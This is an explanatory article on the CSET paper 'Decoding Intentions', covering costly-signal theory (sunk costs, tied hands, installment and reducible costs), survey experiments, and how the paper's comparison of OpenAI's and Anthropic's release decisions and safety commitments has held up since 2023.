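# "Decoding Intentions": the CSET paper on costly signals in AI and its part in OpenAI's 2023 board dispute

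## What the paper asks, and why talk alone is not believed

*Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals* is a paper for policymakers by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023. The paper asks how policymakers can credibly reveal their own intentions in AI and assess those of others. It explores an answer from economics and international relations, where scholars have long studied "costly signals", meaning statements and actions that require some sacrifice from the sender. The paper applies this idea in three case studies. Two concern governments, one on military AI and the other on what the paper calls "democratic AI". The third concerns companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and compares OpenAI with Anthropic.

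OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are rival American AI developers. By May 2026, investors valued them at $730 billion and $965 billion respectively, according to Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026). Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out. She had joined in September 2021, when OpenAI (2021) introduced her as CSET's director of strategy. The paper was specialised, but her two roles brought it into the news. Axios (2023), citing other outlets, called the paper one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board dismissed in November 2023 and who soon returned.

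### The same promise from two kinds of sender

Talk alone is hard to believe when it concerns private information, which is anything one side knows and the other cannot observe. A government knows whether it means to let software choose targets, and a company knows whether it would hold back a profitable model that failed a safety test. Outsiders hear only what each says, and an insincere promise can be worded exactly like a sincere one. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that nobody can credibly convey private information once others know they have an incentive to bluff. This means that even honest senders are not believed on their word alone.

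A *signal* is a statement or action from which others infer something they cannot observe, such as the sender's intentions. *Cheap talk* is a message whose sender stands to lose the same amount, usually nothing, whether or not the sender means it. A *costly signal* exposes the sender to a loss that makes it less attractive to an insincere sender than to a sincere one.

An example with invented numbers shows why a promise alone doesn't persuade a rival. Suppose a government promises to keep a class of weapons under human control, and being believed is worth 10 to it whether or not it means the promise, because rivals relax and allies cooperate. If making the promise requires no sacrifice, sincere and insincere governments both gain 10 by making it, so both make it. A rival who thought the government was as likely to be sincere as insincere still thinks so after hearing the promise.

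Now the government adds an offer to let foreign inspectors in. Any government would lose 4 from inspections, through disruption and exposed secrets. An insincere government would also lose a hidden weapons programme, worth another 10 to it, because the inspectors would find and end it. Its total loss would be 14. The sincere government comes out 6 ahead if it makes the offer, but the insincere one would end up 4 behind, so it doesn't make it. A rival can therefore tell the two apart by who makes the offer.

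The offer's cost alone would not have done this. If the offer had cost both governments 4, both would have made it, and the rival would have learned nothing from it.

| Cost to a sincere sender | Cost to an insincere sender | Who would send it, expecting to be believed (worth 10) | What the receiver can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both | Nothing |
| 4 | 4 | Both | Nothing |
| 4 | 14 | Only the sincere sender | The sender is sincere |
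| 12 | 14 | Neither | Nothing |
| 2 | 7 | Both | Nothing |

The rule behind the table is that a signal must cost the sincere sender less than the value of being believed, and the insincere sender at least that value. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) derives the same minimum cost for the insincere sender in a formal model, and adds that the least costly signal that separates the two senders costs the insincere one exactly the value of being believed. That value is 10 in the example, so an offer that costs the insincere government 14 is somewhat more costly than necessary.

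The last row of the table halves both costs of the working signal. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) considers this case because AI has made much of the mental work that used to set people apart easy. If AI lowers the insincere sender's cost to the sincere sender's, the signal no longer distinguishes them. If AI halves both costs, the signal can still distinguish them, but only when the stakes are smaller. With costs of 2 and 7, it would work if being believed were worth 6, but not if it were worth 10. A long and thoughtful policy document about AI safety was perhaps once weak evidence that somebody had done the thinking, and it is weaker evidence now that a language model can draft one in minutes.

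### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that one side in a conflict can strengthen its position by giving up its freedom to retreat. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight easier to believe.

In a 1973 paper on the job market, Michael Spence contributed the idea that a signal can be informative if it is harder for some people to send than for others. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see a degree. If studying takes able people less effort than it takes others, a degree can separate the two groups even when the courses taught nothing useful for the job. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, rests on the same principle that an applicant's signals are credible to the extent that the knowledge and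 effort needed to produce them differ between applicants.

James Fearon then applied the idea to crises between states. His 1995 work, as Quek recounts it, treats war as one of the bad outcomes that can follow when states cannot signal credibly. Each side knows its own resolve but has reason to exaggerate it, so neither believes the other. In 1997 Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its signals credible. It can immediately spend something it will not get back, or it can arrange to be worse off if it later backs down. Quek added two more, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner adopted all four.

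CSET's summary defines costly signals a little more narrowly than the literature on them does, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price "if they back down or fail to make good" on a promise or threat. That fits a public pledge, but it does not quite fit money spent at the outset, which is gone whether or not the sender keeps its word. "Decoding Intentions" nevertheless counts such spending among its four kinds of costly signal. The definition also leaves out the comparison between senders, on which the whole argument depends, because a cost that is the same for every sender cannot distinguish between them.

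The summary of *Decoding Intentions* gives three reasons for studying costly signals in AI. Private companies lead much of the innovation, their motives may diverge from those of the states where they are headquartered, and competition to deploy more capable systems raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), published some months earlier, proposes judging a signal from an AI developer by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. A statement of ethical principles is weak by this standard, because a developer can easily publish one without following it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage argues that if the problem is left unsolved, militaries and companies that cannot tell whether others mean them harm will cut more corners on safety to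 avoid falling behind.

### Military AI

The first case study in *Decoding Intentions* looks at what major powers signal about AI and autonomy in their armed forces. The first entry in the paper's table of example signals, reprinted on the Japanese-language blog akito-fujita (2023), is a unilateral policy statement committing a government to keep "a human in the loop" for nuclear command and control, meaning that a person rather than a machine makes the decisions.

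On its face this pledge is cheap talk, since a government gives up very little by announcing it. A government that breaks its word loses standing with allies and its own public, but only if somebody notices the breach. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether software waits for an officer's approval, and a programmer could change that setting after an inspector leaves.

In the earlier example, if inspectors found the hidden programme only half the time, the insincere government's expected cost would drop from 14 to 9. That is less than the 10 it gains by being believed, so it would make the offer too. The inspectors would have to succeed at least six times in ten for the offer to be evidence of sincerity. The table of examples also lists sustained verification of AI systems and "intensive compute accounting", which is keeping track of the computing power that AI developers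 use. These measures are valuable partly because they raise the odds of catching a broken pledge.

Detail also makes a pledge a more costly signal, because a government can evade a vague promise without anyone being able to show that it broke it. On the last day of an international summit on military AI in February 2023, the Biden administration released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) reports that the United States wanted it to be far more detailed than the summit's own declaration.

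A government can abandon even a detailed declaration. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* described a defence secretary calling for AI adoption at "wartime speed", and urged Congress to require by law a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The group advocates for that law, and adopting AI quickly does not by itself break the 2023 declaration. Still, the proposal follows the logic of signalling. A president can quickly drop a policy statement, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and a public argument, so a rival has more reason to believe a statute.

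### "Democratic AI"

"Decoding Intentions" uses "democratic AI" to mean building commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy into the way AI technologies are designed, developed and deployed. One of the signals in its table is a government's promise to take predefined actions in response to AI-enabled attacks on democratic societies. A government that names its response in advance will look weak if an attack comes and it does nothing, and that risk makes the promise credible.

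Other entries in the table seem less convincing. One proposes that governments publish due-diligence guidance for companies working in markets where misuse of AI is a systemic risk. Writing such guidance takes a government little effort, and about the same amount whether or not it cares what the companies do. A government could show its sincerity later, by enforcing the guidance even though domestic firms lose business over it.

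According to CSET's summary, "Decoding Intentions" concludes that American signalling on democratic AI sends a powerful message about values but can be "inadvertently costly". It may cause a breach with partners who do not share those values, and it exposes the United States to charges of hypocrisy. A sincere government also bears these costs whenever it needs help from a country that falls short of the principles, so they may deter honest senders as well as dishonest ones.

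Toner gave an example in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. She discussed a data centre planned in the United Arab Emirates with OpenAI's involvement, which a company had presented in a press release as a huge win for democracy. The country is a hereditary autocracy, and Toner said of the claim, "It certainly looks cynical to me." Although the claim came from a company, listeners abroad may well hear it as part of one American message about AI and democracy. Using the word "democracy" this way makes later uses less informative, even if they are sincere.

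### The authors' warnings and advice

Senders usually send several signals at once. *Decoding Intentions* calls this "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can reinforce or contradict one another. When a government and its leading companies give compatible messages, each makes the other more believable, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* calls this coupling a potentially powerful source of costly signalling. The summary also warns that not all signals are intentional. A rival watching the United States sees both the declaration on responsible military use and the call for wartime speed, and has to decide which one reflects the policy. Officials may misread even consistent signals when they don't know enough about a new technology to judge its capabilities, and companies may assess costs differently from governments.

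Transparency brings a harder trade-off because it competes with privacy and security. A state could best prove that a weapon requires human approval by letting a rival examine its software, but this would also teach the rival how to defeat the weapon. An AI company that opened its training data to inspection might expose personal information. "Decoding Intentions" responds that a sender can choose how to reveal a capability and through which channel, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it. A confidential briefing to an ally, for instance, gives away less than publication does, but it is also less credible, since the sender can go back on it more easily when fewer people know.

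Two months after the paper appeared, Daniels applied its argument to President Biden's executive order on AI. He wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about the order and the importance of clear signals in AI policymaking, according to CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). Perry World House says the order required federal agencies to test AI models rigorously and assess their risks. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and he had little to lose by doing so because Biden had made the promise.

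"Decoding Intentions" recommends that governments build costly signals into a coherent strategy and rehearse them. It suggests that officials include them in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, and in focused dialogues with allies and competitors. The aims are to clarify assumptions, reduce the risk of escalation and reach shared understandings about communication in a crisis. The paper cites as a precedent the direct line between Washington and Moscow that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

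"Decoding Intentions" explains the weakness of talk but ends by recommending more of it, because cheap talk fails only when the sender has something to gain by misleading. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war have good reason to tell each other truthfully what an alert or deployment means, so a hotline is useful to them even though a call is cheap talk. Exercises and dialogues can keep an honest signal from being misread. They offer little protection against a government that intends to deceive, whose signals still have to be costly to be believed.

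## The four kinds of costly signal

### Tied hands and sunk costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to make a signal credible, which it calls sinking costs and tying hands. A *sunk cost* is one the sender incurs at the start and does not recover, whatever it does next. The usual example is mobilising troops, which a government has to pay for whether or not it goes on to fight. *Tying hands* means creating a cost that the sender incurs only if it later backs down. For example, voters and other governments may punish a president who publicly vows to defend an ally and then breaks the vow. Political scientists call such punishments *audience costs*.

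Fearon modeled each kind of signal as a game. In equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, leaders never bluff with either signal. A leader who has paid for a signal, or staked a reputation on it, always responds if challenged. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

A numerical example from Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), helps explain why. A state that threatens its rival gains 10 if the rival gives way and loses 10 if it backs down itself. A determined state would lose only 1 by going to war, so it would rather fight than back down. A reluctant state would lose 12 by going to war, so it would back down if the rival stood firm.

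Suppose making the threat requires a mobilisation, which costs the determined state 5 and the reluctant state 11. The reluctant state cannot profit from bluffing, because it would spend 11 to gain 10 even if the rival gave way at once. So only the determined state mobilises, and the rival, knowing this, gives way. But mobilising does not make a reluctant state more willing to fight. If it mobilised anyway and the rival stood firm, it would lose 21 by backing down and 23 by fighting, so it would still back down.

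Suppose instead that the reluctant state's leader makes a public vow that would cost 6 to break. Backing down now costs 16 and war still costs 12, so the state will fight. The vow is believable because it changes what the state will do, but this also makes it dangerous. If the rival stands firm anyway, there will be a war that the reluctant state would otherwise have avoided. Leaders still do better on average with vows, because a vow costs nothing if the rival gives way, while a government has to pay for a mobilisation either way.

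The result about bluffing depends on leaders' ability to choose how large a signal to send. In one of Slantchev's examples, mobilising lowers the reluctant state's payoff by only 7. It would still gain 3 if the rival gave way, so it sometimes bluffs. Even so, the signal lowers the chance that the rival resists from 50% to 15%, which cuts the probability of war by about two thirds.

Fearon thought the models might explain why so many crises look like contests to create audience costs, but acknowledged that leaders sometimes bluff in practice. In a 2012 study of a dozen great-power crises, which Quek quotes, Marc Trachtenberg found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them.

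### Installment and reducible costs

In an article published in January 2021, Quek argued that Fearon's pair, sunk costs and tied hands, was incomplete. A sender incurs sunk costs when it signals, whatever it does afterward, but incurs the costs of tied hands later and only if it backs down. If timing and dependence on conduct can vary separately, there are four combinations, and scholars had named only two.

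An *installment cost* is one that the sender commits to when it sends the signal and pays later, whatever it does next. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, but the United States then has to guard the base, staff it and maintain the weapons. Quek estimates this upkeep at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, compared with $384 million for specialised infrastructure at existing airbases.

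A *reducible cost* is one the sender incurs at the start but can offset later by following through. Somebody who threatens to move out after a quarrel is easier to believe if their bags are already packed, since the packing is wasted only if they stay. Likewise, a government that builds bomb shelters makes its threat to fight more credible, because the shelters would reduce its losses in a war even if they did nothing to help it win.

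Reducible costs may explain why states bother with signals that are cheap and of little military use, a question the political scientist Robert Jervis raised in 1970 about President Kennedy's actions in the Berlin crisis of 1961. Those actions included a civil defence programme and plans for fallout shelters, which Quek counts as reducible costs. In the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later, Khrushchev received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. The report came with news that American forces were on higher alert and a journalist's tip that an invasion was near, so nobody can say how much the hospital preparations influenced him.

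The table shows what each kind of signal costs in total if its price is 10.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Total if it follows through | Total if it backs down | Saved by following through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Installment cost | Later | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tied hands | Later | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reducible cost | At the start | As little as 0 | 10 | Up to 10 |

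The last column is the most important. A sender with a sunk or installment cost bears 10 whether or not it keeps its promise, so the cost gives it no reason to do so. The signal can only show that the sender was willing to accept the cost. Tied hands and reducible costs also add up to 10 to the sender's incentive to keep its promise, which matters if its intentions change or a less sincere successor takes over.

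Tied hands and reducible costs have the same totals in the table, but they are not interchangeable. Breaking a vow costs the sender nothing unless somebody notices and punishes the sender for it. A reducible cost doesn't depend on punishment, because the sender has already paid and can only earn the money back. But the sender has to raise the money first and may never recover it. Quek points out in an appendix that when a threat works, there is no war to fight and so no way to recover the cost, whereas a vow that works is free.

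One weakness of installment costs is that the sender may be able to stop paying them. Some are inescapable, for instance when dismantling a base would cost more than maintaining it. But if a government can easily close the base, a rival should discount the signal. Quek suggests that the sender may then need to tie its hands to make the future payments credible.

### Do the paper's AI examples fit?

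*Decoding Intentions* gives AI examples of all four kinds in its executive summary. For tied hands, it lists policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. A testing commitment counts as tied hands if the developer specifies the tests, sets a date and promises to publish the results, because outsiders could then tell if the developer skipped a test. Even such a commitment does not oblige the developer to hold back a model that does badly.

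"Decoding Intentions" gives as examples of sunk costs licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms, and large investments in testbeds and other test facilities. Licensing fits poorly because most of the expense falls on the companies that need the licences, while the sender is the government that passes the law. The government's own costs are administration, political opposition and perhaps lost business. These are closer to installment costs, because they continue for as long as the law is in force and the government could end them by repealing it.

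A test facility is a better example, because its builder can't get the money back. But the facility is useful only to a government that intends to test AI systems, and for that government the use offsets part of the cost. That part is therefore reducible, which makes the facility a somewhat stronger signal than the paper's label implies.

For installment costs, the paper proposes sustained verification of AI systems and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres. It also puts Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude in this category. Verification and chip accounting fit the category's timing well, since somebody has to pay for inspections and disclose information year after year. A government could expel the inspectors, but everyone would see it, and the embarrassment provides some of the tied-hands support that Quek says installment costs may need.

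The reducible costs are the least convincing. They include investment in more interpretable AI models, which people can understand better. A developer pays for the research at the start and may recover the money later, because a model that engineers understand is easier to repair and sell. However, Quek's definition requires the offset to depend on following through, and the developer would recover the money whether or not it kept a promise about safety. Interpretability fits the definition only if it makes the promise cheaper to keep, as it would for a promise to explain a model's decisions to regulators.

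"Decoding Intentions" defines costly signals in general as those for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands exactly. It roughly fits reducible costs, since a sender that backs down loses its chance of a refund. It fits installment and sunk costs poorly, because the sender pays the same amount whether or not it keeps its word.

The definition still fits some signals that involve sunk costs, because pure cases are rare. Fearon found few examples of a pure sunk cost, and a government that mobilises in public and then does nothing will probably lose face as well as money. But the definition fits such signals only because they also tie hands. The distinction matters in practice because people can easily mistake spending for commitment. A company that has spent heavily on a safety laboratory has shown that it was willing to spend the money, but it has no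 less reason than before to ignore the laboratory's findings.

### Do costly signals persuade people?

The theory assumes that receivers notice costs and draw the right conclusions from them. In December 2017 Quek tested this with 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person to one of 12 groups, each combining one of the four kinds of signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". For example, the tied-hands group with the highest cost read that X's cost would be 0 if it carried out its threat and 10 if it did not. Everyone then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

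| Kind of signal | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from cost 0 to cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (not statistically significant) |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Quek concludes that all four kinds can improve credibility when the cost is high, and that only reducible costs do so when it is low. This slightly overstates the evidence for installment costs. An installment cost of 10 was more credible than a cost of 2, but not clearly more credible than no cost at all, perhaps because people give less weight to future payments. This weakens the case for chip accounting and sustained verification, at least as ways to impress the public.

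For the other kinds, a cost of 2 was no better than nothing. The averages were slightly lower, but these differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that small signals might fail because a half-hearted signal may imply that the sender lacks the resolve to send a larger one.

The ratings at a cost of 10 match the theory fairly well. Tied hands and reducible costs, which give the sender a reason to follow through, both scored about 4.9, and the other two scored about 4.3. But the ratings at a cost of 0 are a reason for caution, because the averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though all four groups were judging a free threat. That gap of 1.34 can only come from the wording or from chance, and it is larger than the effect of a cost of 10 for every kind of signal except reducible costs. The participants also saw the sender's costs as numbers, which real governments never do.

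Quek had earlier run signalling games in which players had something at stake, with one group on Mechanical Turk and another in a laboratory at MIT. In the results, published in 2016, senders who were randomly given more reason to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts. Receivers, however, were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. The cost was only 2 on the same scale of 0 to 10, but by the theory's calculations that was enough for receivers to tell determined senders from bluffers. Threats that cost nothing also worked surprisingly often, deterring 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory.

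*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved they thought a country was, and the same was true of the public. This makes Quek's results with ordinary Americans more relevant to governments. But the experiment did not vary the size of the cost, so it cannot show how large the cost must be to influence a politician.

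Survey participants see little besides the signal, whereas real leaders also have intelligence reports, personal impressions and their own theories about the adversary. In an article in *International Security*, Yarhi-Milo found that leaders often disregard costly signals in favour of information that is easier to produce but more vivid, such as the impression an opponent makes in person. So even if a government spends heavily on verification of its AI systems, a rival's leader could give more weight to a boastful speech.

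### Could the United States credibly promise restraint?

Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds to a harder case in *Demonstrating Restraint*, published that February. Some people expect that the first country with AI systems better than humans at most mental work could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure this is possible, but they worry that a rival who believed it might attack the United States first. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten the survival of other states.

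Sunk and installment costs fail here because an aggressive government gains more from being believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained government and 100 to one that plans to conquer its rivals later. The restrained government would spend at most 10 on a signal, and the aggressive one would spend that much too, so the restrained government can't distinguish itself by spending more. Patell and Guest add that spending on making AI systems obey their rules may be weak evidence of restraint, since developers and governments would want obedient systems anyway.

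Tied hands could work in principle, but in this example the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be more than 90. Patell and Guest doubt that any audience would impose it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and other states might no longer be able to. A government that sincerely promises restraint today may also change its mind once it has overwhelming power, and its successors may never have shared the intention.

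They find reducible costs more promising and suggest an escrow, in which a third party holds American assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its word. A fixed return date would defeat the purpose, because the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. Instead, it could keep a large number of AI chips in another country indefinitely and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. By Quek's definitions, this version looks more like tied hands, since the United States could keep using its chips and would lose them only if it reneged. The advantage over a public vow is that the host would already hold collateral.

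The escrow would have to be enormous, because powerful AI might create fortunes far larger than today's. An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack both its main target and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

Patell and Guest also consider removing the option of aggression, for example with AI systems that would refuse to help with it. This is the clearest example of a burnt bridge, but developers cannot yet make their systems refuse reliably. A rival would also need to know that there was no secret system without the restriction. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a less extreme situation, in which rivals doubt that the United States will gain such an advantage or would want to use it this way. Several imperfect signals together might then persuade a rival that waiting is safer than starting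 a war.

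## How the paper compared OpenAI and Anthropic, and how the comparison has held up

The third case study in *Decoding Intentions* covers two occasions when AI companies went "beyond public statements". OpenAI released a *system card* with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic held back Claude. A system card is a public document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner criticised both companies' signalling but judged Anthropic more favourably, and Altman objected to the comparison.

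### What the authors wrote about each company

A system card takes staff time to produce, and the developer risks some embarrassment by listing its own product's faults. "Decoding Intentions" says that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks received the card well. It suggests that the card did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI cared about safety, because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier.

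In November 2022 OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview". It ran on GPT-3.5, a less advanced model that OpenAI's customers were already using, and "Decoding Intentions" presumes this is why OpenAI did not publish such detailed safety tests for it. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" for releasing products faster. The paper compares this to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentions criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of people who label its data, and "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The paper argues that all this drowned out the system card, even though OpenAI had not meant any of it as a signal.

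In the disputed sentence, "Decoding Intentions" says that Anthropic, by delaying its own release until another company had released a similarly capable product, showed its willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The authors classed the delay as an installment cost, one that a sender commits to when it signals and pays later, because Anthropic accepted a loss of future revenue. They interpreted the delay as an attempt to promote better norms in the industry.

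They also thought that few people had noticed the delay, because Anthropic had buried its explanation in a long document. Anthropic published that document, *Core views on AI safety*, on 8 March 2023. It runs to several thousand words, and the delay gets two sentences about halfway down, in a bullet point about research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller.

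The bullet point confirms the delay but does not mention lost revenue or corner-cutting. It does say that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, so the authors could reasonably infer that the company was worried about a race. But their claim that the delay made Anthropic's commitments to safety more credible is in tension with their claim that it went largely unnoticed, because a signal cannot persuade people who have not seen it.

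OpenAI had also held back a finished model. It spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before launching GPT-4, partly because of the danger of a race between developers, according to the model's system card. If Claude's delay counts as a costly signal, this one should too. The difference is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of those eight months.

### Was Claude's delay an installment cost?

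Unlike the upkeep of Quek's nuclear base, the lost revenue was a cost that Anthropic could end at any time by releasing Claude. If the delay cost a hypothetical $5 million a month, ten months would cost $50 million, but Anthropic had not committed itself to losing more than the first $5 million when it decided to wait.

The best reply is that some of the loss continued after the release. ChatGPT was already widely known by then, and Anthropic could not win all the customers it might have had by launching first. It would keep losing business because of the delay whatever it did next, which is close to Quek's definition. The revenue lost before the release looks more like a sunk cost, since Anthropic could not recover it. Nobody knows how large either loss was, because nobody knows how many people would have used Claude in 2022.

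A more serious objection is that a company whose product was not ready would also have delayed, and would have lost nothing by it. Suppose half of all AI companies are cautious and hold back a new model nine times in ten, while the other half hold one back six times in ten, only because their products often need more work. An outsider who sees a delay should raise their estimate of the chance that the company is cautious from 50% to only 60%. If the outsider could confirm that the product was ready, and incautious companies held back a ready product only one time in ten, the estimate would rise to 90%.

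Some people apparently did have such evidence. One commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the document, said that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. But policymakers had only Anthropic's word. A model good enough for safety research may still be too slow or unreliable to sell.

The same commenter doubted that the delay had done much to prevent a race. Their best guess, with about 30% confidence, was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive Claude demo. Another participant replied that OpenAI may have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic showed restraint. Both can be true, and the delay can still be evidence of good intentions even if it failed to prevent a race.

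Anthropic also explained the delay only afterwards, as it began to deploy Claude and had a commercial reason to look responsible. A company can publicize the past decisions that make it look good and keep quiet about the rest. But if Anthropic held Claude back for months without telling people why, it probably wasn't doing so to impress them. This makes the delay better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2022, but a worse example of signalling, since policymakers could not respond to it at the time.

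### Promises that lapsed

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared AI developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the other companies at the top. The institute's view of OpenAI and Anthropic was similar to that of the 2023 paper. But a good grade for current practices does not show that a company will keep to them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone back on things they had led people to expect.

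In the document that explained Claude's delay, Anthropic also said it would soon make "externally legible commitments" to develop models above a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made such commitments later in 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which had applied regardless of what its competitors did.

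Anthropic had written the policy and could change it, so only critics, customers, employees and investors could impose a penalty. Some critics did, including the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", who cited the decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). Three months after the change, investors valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI, so they seem to have been less bothered.

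Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the pressure to weaken such promises grows as the commercial stakes rise. In terms of the theory, the penalty for breaking a promise may stay the same while the gain from breaking it grows. Bad publicity that would have made a small start-up keep its promises in 2023 may be far too weak to deter a company worth nearly a trillion dollars from breaking them.

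Anthropic's defenders can say that pausing alone might only let less careful rivals take the lead, so a company could be sincere both in making the promise and in changing its mind. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise.

OpenAI's lapse involved system cards, which *Decoding Intentions* had treated as OpenAI's signal of care. According to an April news report, *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), the company released its deep research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card. It then released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. Because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, it could skip the card without admitting that it had broken a promise. The report also criticised Google for publishing safety reports late.

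### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI has kept other commitments. In August 2024, it and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) records that the institute and its British counterpart tested a version of o1 before deployment. OpenAI had to share an unreleased product with two governments and risk an unwelcome finding. The burden was probably modest, though, and the card left out the institutes' results.

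Deep research is also an example of restraint. OpenAI first offered the tool only to Pro subscribers, and its *deep research system card* says the company then took time for further testing before releasing it more widely. During those weeks OpenAI gave up possible revenue from other customers, much as Anthropic had with Claude. The same doubt applies, because a company short of computing power would also have started with a small group and could have given the same explanation.

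Anthropic held back a model again in 2026, and this time it explained why immediately. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for broad release. It gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before less responsible developers had similar models. Those companies could see that Mythos worked, which answers the objection that the model might not have been ready.

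Anthropic could still end this cost by releasing the model, and it did so two months later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus complains that the company "tacked some guardrails on" and released the model, and says that its valuation had jumped after the original announcement. If calling a model too dangerous to sell makes a company more valuable, an insincere company would do it too. But a sincere company would also release the model once it had adequate safeguards, so the quality of those safeguards is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the two-month wait.

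In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. That was cheap talk until 30 November, when he announced in a sequel that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

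Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small partly because Anthropic continued its other research and development.

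The forecast measures how much time the world gained, but the strength of a signal depends on what the sender lost. The two are related here, because if Anthropic will reach the same capabilities only a few days late, it has probably not given up much of its position in the race. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement, and a share price can also rise because investors value a reputation for caution.

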